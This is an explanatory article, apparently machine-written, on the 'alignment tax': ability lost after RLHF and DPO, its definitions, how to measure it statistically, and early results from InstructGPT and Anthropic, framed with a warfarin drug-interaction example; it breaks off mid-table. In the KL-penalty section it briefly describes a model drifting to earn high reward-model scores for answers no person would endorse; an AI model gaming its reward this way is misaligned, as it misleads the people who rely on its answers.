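# The alignment tax in language models: ability lost after preference optimisation, and what it costs in medicine

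## What preference optimisation is and what the alignment tax means

The alignment tax is a loss of ability that can follow when developers train a language model on human preferences. Companies that build chat assistants collect people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the model to write more answers like the ones people chose. This usually makes the model more helpful and less likely to give dangerous advice, but sometimes it also lowers the model's scores on tests largely unrelated to those choices, such as reading comprehension, translation or arithmetic. The size of the loss varies between models and methods, and sometimes scores rise instead, which researchers call an alignment bonus. The loss matters in medicine because a model trained to be polite and careful with patients must still identify dangerous drug combinations.

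### From raw text to preferred answers

Given some text, a language model produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes by picking one token after another. In pre-training, developers run a vast body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Most of the model's factual knowledge comes from this stage, which produces the base model.

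A base model continues the text it is given, even if that leaves a question unanswered. Suppose a patient types that they take warfarin and asks whether they can use ibuprofen for back pain. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. That fact may well appear many times in the model's training data, but the model may still respond with another patient's question, because one question often follows another on web forums.

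Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by training the model on example answers written by people, in much the same way as in pre-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard sequence. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. Two further stages turned the result into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

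SFT needs someone who can write a good answer, but choosing the better of two answers is often easier, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Preference optimisation trains the model on such choices. For example, the SFT model writes two answers to the warfarin question. One warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding and tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller. The other says yes, ibuprofen is a common painkiller and works well for back pain. A labeler marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected. The prompt and its two marked answers are called a preference pair.

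Ouyang's contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 training prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two labelers agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeler. The instructions generally told labelers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. But a labeler who has never heard of the warfarin problem may not realise they should skip it and may prefer the friendly "yes", so the preference pair can record a medically wrong choice.

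### The reward model and the KL penalty

To train on choices, developers need a formula that links a choice to a number. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r^*(x,y_w))}{\exp(r^*(x,y_w)) + \exp(r^*(x,y_l))} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (w for "wins") and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "loses"). The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The function $r^*$ gives each answer a reward, a score that nobody observes directly. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If the bleeding warning has a reward of 2.0 and the careless "yes" has 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula predicts that about 82% of people would choose the warning. Adding ten to both rewards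 would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates these hidden scores first. Developers train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. They then train the language model itself to write answers that score well. The goal of that last step, as Rafailov and colleagues set it out, is to make this quantity as large as possible:

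$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts from the training data and the answers the model writes to them, so the first half is the average reward.

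The second half is the KL penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the model's own answers, and is zero when the two models match. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a reward of 2.0 whose log-probability has risen by 5 contributes 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5.

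The penalty exists largely because the reward model was trained on the SFT model's answers and is unreliable on text that differs greatly from them. Without the penalty, the model being trained may drift towards such text and get high rewards for answers that no person would endorse. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied, since the model might otherwise give only a few high-scoring replies.

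Early RLHF used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. Many later projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt and therefore needs less memory. Both require the model to keep generating text during training, which is slow and takes a lot of computing power.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the RLHF objective has an exact best solution: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divide by a number $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the two models:

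$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best solution for reward $r$. Nobody can cheaply compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. It cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a quantity that training tries to make small:

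$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected answer. The average is over all preference pairs.

Training widens the gap between how much more probable the chosen answer has become since the start and how much more probable the rejected one has become. The reference model and $\beta$ serve the same purpose as the KL penalty, so the loss needs no separate term.

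Here is the calculation for the warfarin pair, with invented log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (warns of bleeding) | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected ("yes, it works well") | −38 | −43 | −5 |

The gap between the changes is 2 − (−5) = 7. Multiplied by $\beta$ it is 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.668, so the loss is −log 0.668, or about 0.40. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both changes are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Training has therefore made progress on this pair by reducing the loss from 0.69 to 0.40.

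Suppose the log-probabilities had ended at −44 and −47 instead. The changes are −2 and −9, the gap is again 7, and the loss is the same 0.40, but the good answer is now about seven times less probable than before training. Probability has moved from both answers to other text, and the loss does not determine whether that text is a better warning or nonsense.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines the conditions under which DPO can be derived from RLHF. One condition, clear from the algebra, is that people's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

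Each of these objectives is an average over the preference data or over similar prompts, and none includes a term for the accuracy of answers to anything else. The KL penalty comes closest, but it also covers only the training prompts, and it measures distance from the old model whether or not the old answer was right. During training, a model could learn to score very well on the warfarin pair and start getting insulin doses wrong, and the loss would be no higher.

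Ouyang and colleagues also tried a variant called PPO-ptx, which adds a term that rewards the model for giving high probability to samples of its pre-training text. This protects old abilities more directly, but it still rewards likely text rather than correct answers.

### Defining the tax

Since the training objective doesn't register the loss, someone has to measure it separately. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, give a definition that fits most of the research. Take $K$ benchmarks, meaning standard tests, that don't overlap with the preference data. Let $c_k(\pi)$ be a model's score on test $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

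$$C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi), \qquad F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta)$$

$C$ is the mean score, and $F$, the alignment tax, is the reference model's mean score minus the tuned model's. Kim and colleagues call $F$ catastrophic forgetting, a general term for losing an earlier ability through later training. A positive $F$ means a loss, and a negative $F$ means an alignment bonus.

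Their matching measure of benefit uses preference pairs that the developers kept out of training. Preference accuracy $A$ is the share of those pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher log-probability than the rejected one. The alignment gain is the rise in that share:

$$R(\pi_\theta) = A(\pi_\theta) - A(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In the table above, the reference model ranks the warfarin pair in the wrong order (−42 against −38) and the tuned model ranks it correctly (−40 against −43). A held-out pair with those numbers would count towards the gain.

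A mean can hide a large loss on a single test. Suppose a reference model scores 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70 on three tests, and a tuned model scores 0.62, 0.41 and 0.68. The means are 0.60 and 0.57, so the tax is 3 points on average, but the score on the second test fell by 9 points. If that test measures drug knowledge, the average is the wrong number to look at.

The measured tax also depends on the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues compared their tuned models with GPT-3, the base model, so the losses they report include the effects of SFT. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares the model after RLHF with the same model just after instruction tuning, a form of SFT. This second comparison isolates the effect of preference optimisation, so it matches the definition above.

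A difference in scores measures a loss without explaining it. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) objects that the field had no mathematical definition beyond this and proposes a geometric one. It assumes that safety and each ability correspond to directions in the space of the model's internal states. The "tax rate" $\tau$ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the ability directions span. It ranges from 0, when safety is at right angles to every ability, to 1, when safety lies entirely within that space. If training can move the internal state by at most a distance $B$, the safety gain possible without reducing ability is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. At a tax rate of 0.19, 90% of the full gain would be possible without reducing ability.

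Squaring removes the sign, so $\tau$ is also 1 when safety and an ability point in exactly the same direction, in which case a push towards safety raises both. The rate is therefore better read as a measure of how strongly the two are linked than of how much ability is lost. For a finished model, the practical way to measure loss is still to compare benchmark scores from before and after preference optimisation.

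### Where the term comes from

The term "alignment tax" predates preference-tuned chatbots. Wiktionary's entry on *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply competent. Yudkowsky seems to have been concerned with time, since the EA Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* lists his 2017 article "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page still uses the term broadly, to cover developer time, extra computation and lower performance. By that account, if the tax were zero, there would be no reason to deploy an unaligned system.

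Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made the idea testable on language models, using the terms "taxes" and "bonuses". They tested prompting and context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it always had a long instructive prompt. Neither method is preference optimisation. Their larger models showed no significant tax, which they suggested might be linked to larger models forgetting less.

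Ouyang and colleagues then applied the term to RLHF, after plain PPO training lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks. They worried that a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable" on the affected tasks. If the safer model is worse at translation, people who need translations will pick the other one, and a training method with a high tax might never be widely adopted. They use the term slightly inconsistently. In the results, the tax is the drop in scores that plain PPO causes, but in the discussion, a drop counts as a tax only if the developers can't undo it. Under the definition above, each finished model has its own tax, whether or not its developers took steps to reduce it.

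Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, later separated three meanings of the term in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike notes that it can also be expressed as the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance. Development taxes are the effort and money spent on alignment, in researchers' time, computing power and payments to labelers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for the GPT-3 pipeline and closer to three once the team could reuse its data and code.

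These taxes can change independently. For example, mixing old training text into a run may reduce the performance tax but add to the development tax. Leike expected the performance tax to matter most in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch to a less aligned rival. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways. From here on, "alignment tax" means only the performance tax.

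### The benchmarks

Research on the alignment tax often uses six tests. Two are scored with F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The other four count correct answers. Only MedQA is entirely medical, and its questions are more like exam questions than what a worried person might ask about a drug such as warfarin.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score |
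|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a short passage; version 2 adds questions that the passage can't answer | F1 |
| DROP | Answer questions about a paragraph that require counting, adding or comparing | F1 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible continuation of a short description; a language model wrote the wrong options | Accuracy |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, several of them medical | Accuracy |
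| GSM8K | Solve school-level word problems in arithmetic | Accuracy of the final answer |
| MedQA | Answer multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams | Accuracy |

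## How to measure what a model has lost

Researchers measure the alignment tax as the difference between a model's test scores before and after preference optimisation. The result depends on which two checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) they compare, what the tests contain, how a program marks the answers and how much the scores would vary anyway. It is safest to settle these points before looking at the results, because a different choice on any of them can make a loss appear or vanish.

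### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a developer gives the same 1,000 questions to three checkpoints of one model. The base model gets 70.0% right, the SFT model 68.5% and the final model, after DPO, 66.5%. The tax is 3.5 points measured from the base model and 2.0 points measured from the SFT model. A developer deciding whether to change the preference data or raise $\beta$ needs the 2.0-point figure, because the model lost the other 1.5 points during SFT.

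*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two baselines. It defines the tax as the loss of ability relative to the pre-trained model, but its experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which Alibaba and Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. A loss measured from there leaves out any ability lost during the earlier tuning. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) avoids this problem by starting all eight training runs from one SFT checkpoint and using it as the baseline.

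A base model is also hard to test because it may have learned an answer but not give it in the format the marking program accepts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, put worked examples in their base models' prompts only to teach the format. They concluded that much of the improvement after tuning came from better instruction-following. Such a gain can offset a loss of knowledge in the final score.

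### Choosing the tests

The tests have to cover material outside the preference data, so checking for identical prompts is not enough. None of Yuan's 480 test prompts appeared word for word in the training data. But the tests and the preference pairs both concerned US company filings, and in one task at least 81 of the 160 questions drew on the same company and filing section as a preference pair. Yuan acknowledges that the model may have kept its score on that task partly because the material was familiar. Similarly, if the preference data contain many examples about warfarin, a new warfarin question is a poor test of ability outside those data.

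The choice of benchmark also matters, because questions that every version of a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, do not show how the versions differ. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT. They first tried out eleven benchmarks, asking every version 30 questions from each, ten times per question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, only two of the 30 questions had a success rate between 10% and 90% for any version, compared with 21 of the 30 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

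Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend dropping questions whose marks are unlikely to change. They study models altered to need less memory or computation, for example by storing the weights in fewer bits. When they ran a Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, its answers to 5,604 of them were either always right or always wrong. The remaining questions, about half the test, still caught 2,116 of the 2,472 changes between right and wrong that 4-bit weights caused.

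That saves time, but it is risky when looking for lost knowledge. The 356 missed changes were on questions that the original model had always got right or always got wrong. A drug interaction that a model used to report every time and now omits would be missed in the same way.

A report should also give the result for each test separately, because an average can hide a large loss on one of them. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on labelled examples of a new task and then measured its performance on four unrelated tests. At one learning rate, the average score fell by 2.0 points, while the score on the worst-affected test fell by 9.6.

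### Fixing the prompts and the scoring

Both checkpoints must be tested with the same questions, prompt wording, limits on answer length and marking rules. This is easy to get wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined public records of models before and after compression and found pairs in which the two models had answered different sets of questions, which readers could not have noticed from the published averages alone.

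Strict scoring can make a model appear to have lost an ability it still has. One of Yuan's tasks was to extract the company, section and date from a passage. Partway through preference training, the model began writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", which was the right section in a different format. Strict text matching counted these answers as wrong and gave an accuracy of 0.616, averaged over the eight runs. When the scoring program accepted equivalent forms, accuracy was 0.988.

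Singh found a similar effect on GSM8K without any training. Changing the rule that extracts the final number from a written solution raised one model's accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same text.

Looser scoring can hide errors that matter. Xu and Wu found that scores on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions about the form of an answer, fell 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the benchmark's own looser scoring, which ignores small differences in layout, they fell 0.04 points. A person reading the answers would barely notice the change, but a program that requires an exact format might fail. For example, "10 mg" and "10 milligrams" mean the same thing in a prescription, but a hospital's software may accept only one of them. A rule loose enough to also accept "10 mcg" would miss a thousandfold error in the dose.

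It therefore makes sense to report both scores, and to list the acceptable forms before testing the tuned model. Yuan did this, sorting every answer into four groups: exact match, equivalent form, wrong content and unreadable format. This breakdown lets a reader distinguish lost knowledge from a change in style.

The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, also affects the measured loss. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so its answers are nearly repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes what the test measures. For example, a model might answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time before tuning and 60% of the time after. At temperature zero it would answer correctly in both cases, and the test would miss the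 loss. The test should use the temperature that the model's users will get.

### Comparing question by question

The next step is to compare the two models' answers question by question. Here is one way the SFT model could have scored 68.5% and the DPO model 66.5%.

| | DPO model right | DPO model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model right | 625 | 60 | 685 |
| SFT model wrong | 40 | 275 | 315 |
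| Total | 665 | 335 | 1,000 |

The DPO model newly misses 60 questions, 6% of the whole test, and newly gets 40 right. The net loss is 20 questions, or 2.0 points, which hides most of the new errors. Harmon and colleagues argue that this matters because facts are not interchangeable, so knowing one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. In medicine, what the model has learned about eczema doesn't help a patient on warfarin.

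Researchers divide these counts in different ways. Harmon and colleagues call the 60 questions forgetting and divide by all 1,000, which gives 6.0%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the "negative flip rate", which is the 60 divided by the 685 questions the old model got right, or 8.8%. Cho and colleagues report the complement, retention, which here is 625 out of 685, or 91.2%.

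A model's average score often stays nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 256 MedQA questions, then gave it four tests of reasoning and common sense. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so the mean score rose by only 0.05 percentage points. This was supervised training, but gains can offset losses in the same way after preference optimisation. Across Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median share of questions that went from right to wrong or wrong to right was about five times the median change in score. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

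Not every newly missed question is a forgotten fact, and one reason is guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options. With four options, three guesses in four are wrong, so the SFT model's 31.5% of wrong answers imply another 10.5% that were lucky. The DPO model gets 33.5% of questions wrong, so chance alone should turn about 33.5% of those lucky answers into errors:

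$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1} = \frac{0.315 \times 0.335}{3} \approx 0.035$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct answers. Subtracting 3.5 points leaves 2.5% forgotten. The same amount comes off the gains, which shrink from 4.0% to 0.5%, so the net loss is still 2.0 points. (Harmon and colleagues' own illustration, a fall from 80% to 70%, should come to 8% by this formula and not the "about 6%" that they print.)

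The correction probably removes too much here because it treats the guesses before and after training as independent. A tuned model is a slightly altered copy of its reference model and will often repeat the same guess. The formula would predict some changed answers even between two identical copies, which would have none.

Answers also vary from run to run. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same Llama model at temperature zero, 1.3% of the marks changed. Changing the hardware or the serving software, which in theory makes no difference, changed up to 2.8%. This happens because of rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, which occasionally changes the token the model chooses. Running the reference model twice shows how many changes to expect from this alone.

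The problem is much larger when a model samples its answers. Xu and Wu asked each of three GPT versions the same 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. They found 202 such cases across nine comparisons, all of which also included reliable gains. In one comparison, the average score on olympiad mathematics rose by 7.3 points, while 6% of the problems became reliably worse.

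They then kept a single random answer per question from each version. 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of them were among the 202 reliable losses. So about half of the apparent losses were noise or smaller changes, and using one answer per question missed more than half of the reliable ones. Single answers may be good enough for estimating the average, but they don't reliably show which facts a model has lost.

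### Testing the difference

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of uncertainty in the average score. Prediction noise arises because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another 1,000 equally good ones would have given a slightly different score. Asking each question several times reduces only prediction noise. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, four answers per question halve the total variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

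Comparing the two models on the same questions helps with data noise, because a hard question is usually hard for both. With $b$ answers lost, $c$ gained and $n$ questions, the change $d$ and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) are

$$d = \frac{c-b}{n} = \frac{40-60}{1000} = -0.020, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} \approx 0.010$$

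The change is −2.0 points with a standard error of 1.0. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −3.96 to −0.04. It just excludes zero, so the loss is detectable. A researcher who treated the paired runs as separate samples would get a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from −6.1 to +2.1, which includes zero, and so would not detect the loss.

Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact form of McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the questions on which the two models differ. If tuning had made no difference overall, each of those 100 questions would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the chance of 60 or more losses would be 2.8%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 5.7%, just above the usual 5% limit. A researcher looking only for losses can use the 2.8% figure, but has to decide that before seeing which way the scores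 moved.

Developers usually want to show that a model has lost nothing important, which requires an equivalence test. Failing to detect a loss isn't enough, because a test with 50 questions would rarely detect one. In an equivalence test, the developer sets a margin in advance, which is the largest acceptable change, and then tries to rule out anything larger. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against a gain as large. Each allows a 5% risk of error, so a model passes when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin.

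In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −3.6 to −0.4, which fits inside a margin of 5 points but not one of 3. The same 1,000 answers therefore show both a detectable loss and equivalence at the 5-point margin. The model has probably lost something, but very probably less than 5 points. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, and losing 5 points of drug knowledge may be far too much.

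*NOLLI* (2026) tested whether models' scores on Korean and English versions of the same puzzles were equivalent within a margin of 10 points. Four models showed detectable differences of up to 4.8 points and still passed, which the paper describes as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". *MoE-Sieve* (2026) used several margins to compare a fine-tuning method that needs less compute with the full version. On one task the average scores differed by only 0.30 points, but scores varied so much between runs that the two methods passed the equivalence test at a margin of 3 points and failed it at 2.

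A reader can't judge a claim of equivalence without knowing its margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a margin stated in advance. Yuan set a 5-point margin before the main runs and acknowledges that the choice was a matter of judgement.

Narrow margins take many questions. If two models are truly equal overall but disagree on a share $p$ of the questions, an 80% chance of passing at margin $m$ takes about

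$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,p}{m^2}$$

With 10% disagreement, as in the example, the test needs about 950 questions for a margin of 3 points and 2,140 for 2 points. Singh's published tables use 0.842 in place of 1.282, which covers failure on only one of the two sides and gives roughly a 60% chance of passing. The 2,164 questions listed for MMLU at 2 points should therefore be nearer 3,000. The test needs many more questions when there is a real loss. If the true loss is 2 points and the margin is 3, the test has to detect the 1-point difference between them, which takes more than 6,000 questions.

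These formulas assume the questions are independent. But DROP and SQuAD attach many questions to each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP.

One trained checkpoint may lose more or less ability than another run of the same recipe. Yuan therefore required two intervals to fit inside the margin, one for variation between the eight runs and one for variation between questions. On one of the three tasks, only the interval for variation between runs fit.

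Pooling the questions from several benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them. For a Llama model with 8-bit weights, Kübler and colleagues got a p-value of 0.21 from the pooled questions, which suggests no loss. A test of the largest drop on any one benchmark, adjusted for having selected it, gave 0.014. With enough questions, a test can also detect trivial losses. They detected a drop of 0.3 points in a larger Llama model using about 20,000 questions.

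### Counting the loss in computing power

Leike's alternative unit in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is the extra computation, at the time of answering, that recovers the old score. Suppose the DPO model returns from 66.5% to 68.5% if it writes two answers to every question and submits the better one, a method called best-of-2. It now does twice the work for the same score, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of the questions, the total work is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the original and the tax is 30%. (Leike puts this second case at 40%, counting all four answers instead of the three extra ones.)

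This method expresses a loss of points as an amount of money, which helps a company compare two models. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The method's weak point is choosing the better answer. A program can check some arithmetic, but picking the safer of two replies about warfarin requires a person or another model that can already recognise the bleeding risk.

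The measure also works only if the model still sometimes gives the right answer. A model that gives the warning 30% of the time has a 51% chance of giving it at least once in two independent attempts. If the model has stopped giving the warning altogether, more attempts will not restore the old score.

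## Losses and gains reported for models trained against a reward model

Much of the argument over whether RLHF reduces ability goes back to four comparisons from 2022 to 2024. OpenAI reported large losses in GPT-3, and a month later Anthropic reported gains in its bigger models. OpenAI then found almost no average change in GPT-4, while a mostly academic team found losses in a small open model. Developers have since replaced these models, but people still cite the results as general facts about RLHF. The results conflict less than they seem, because the teams ran different tests and only some of the prompts contained worked examples.

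### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues published scores for the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and for its SFT and PPO versions. The PPO scores below are for the version trained without the added pre-training text. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. TruthfulQA consists of questions that some people would answer with a popular myth, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and the score here is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative. In RTE, the model reads a short passage and judges whether a conclusion follows from it.

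| Test | Worked examples in prompt | Base | SFT | PPO | Base to SFT | SFT to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | None | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | −6.63 | −13.99 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 15 | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | −4.86 | −8.49 |
| DROP (F1) | 4 passages | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | +0.58 | −8.07 |
| DROP (F1) | None | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | −11.74 | −2.71 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 6 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +2.0 | +48.1 |
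| RTE (%) | None | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | +0.7 | +13.4 |
| RTE (%) | 15 | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | +8.6 | +1.1 |

On SQuAD, the PPO model scored 20.62 points below GPT-3. The SFT step accounted for 32% of that gap and the PPO step for 68%. The split for translation was similar, at 36% and 64%. On DROP with examples, the SFT model scored slightly higher than GPT-3, so the whole loss appeared at the PPO step. Without examples, the SFT step accounted for 81% of the loss on DROP.

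These shares are calculated from the table's scores and may misstate PPO's effect, because PPO didn't start from the SFT model in the table. That model went through the demonstration data 16 times. PPO's starting checkpoint went through it only twice, with 10% pre-training text mixed in, and the published results include no benchmark scores for it. If this checkpoint kept more of GPT-3's ability than the SFT model in the table, which seems likely, PPO reduced ability more than the last column suggests.

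The TruthfulQA score rose by 50 points, but OpenAI had asked its labelers to consider truthfulness, so the test measures something close to what the training rewarded. Some of the improvement also comes from saying less. When the PPO model was prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 87.9% of its answers were true, but only 38.2% were both true and informative.

RTE is further from the training goal, and there the PPO step added 13.4 points without examples in the prompt. GPT-3 had scored only 56.3% on this yes-or-no test, so it may often have misinterpreted the prompt. With 15 examples, the PPO step added just 1.1 points, or three questions out of 277. On SQuAD, however, the PPO step lowered the score by 14.0 points with or without examples.

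Ouyang and colleagues still called their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique", because mixing in pre-training text had recovered most of the losses.

### Anthropic's alignment bonus

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic in April 2022, reported the opposite result for large models. The team trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion weights, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers chatted with the models, mostly the largest, and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the rejected one. The two tasks produced about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The team then trained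 the models with PPO, without adding pre-training text.

Bai and colleagues tested each model before and after RLHF on MMLU, HellaSwag, three sets of school science questions (two from ARC, and OpenBookQA), LAMBADA (in which the model supplies the last word of a passage), and the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA. On prompts without examples, small models were less accurate after RLHF, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion weights were more accurate. On prompts with examples, the two largest models did about as well after RLHF as before. Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at about 10 billion weights and describe the losses below it as severe.

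"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that, for large models, the answer to whether alignment training compromises capabilities is "an almost-categorical no". Its evidence better supports "no loss on average". Without examples in the prompt, the large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, and with examples the gains disappeared. The TriviaQA exception matters because, of the seven tests, only TriviaQA asks for a fact without offering a passage or a list of options, which makes it the most similar to a patient asking whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin.

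Programming is a better test of whether RLHF helps outside its own subject, because the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues applied the same RLHF to models they had already fine-tuned on Python. On HumanEval, which runs the functions a model writes to see if they work, small models got worse and large ones improved. But a base code model did slightly better than the RLHF models when its prompt included a few friendly sample conversations, with a couple of coding examples among them. The models evidently had the skill before RLHF, and the training made it easier to use.

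### Does size protect a model?

Bai and colleagues thought that larger models gain from RLHF partly because they forget less when they learn something new, as earlier experiments had suggested. They also suggested that the reward model may have scored small models' answers badly because it was trained on little text like theirs. Nearly all the answers that people compared came from 52B models. Their multiple-choice prompts also listed the options in a format that tended to help large models and hurt small ones, which makes some scores jump suddenly with size. Training a small model on comparisons of its own answers would be one way to separate these explanations.

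OpenAI's scores show the opposite. Here is the change from GPT-3 to the plain PPO model at each of the three sizes Ouyang and colleagues trained.

| Test | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
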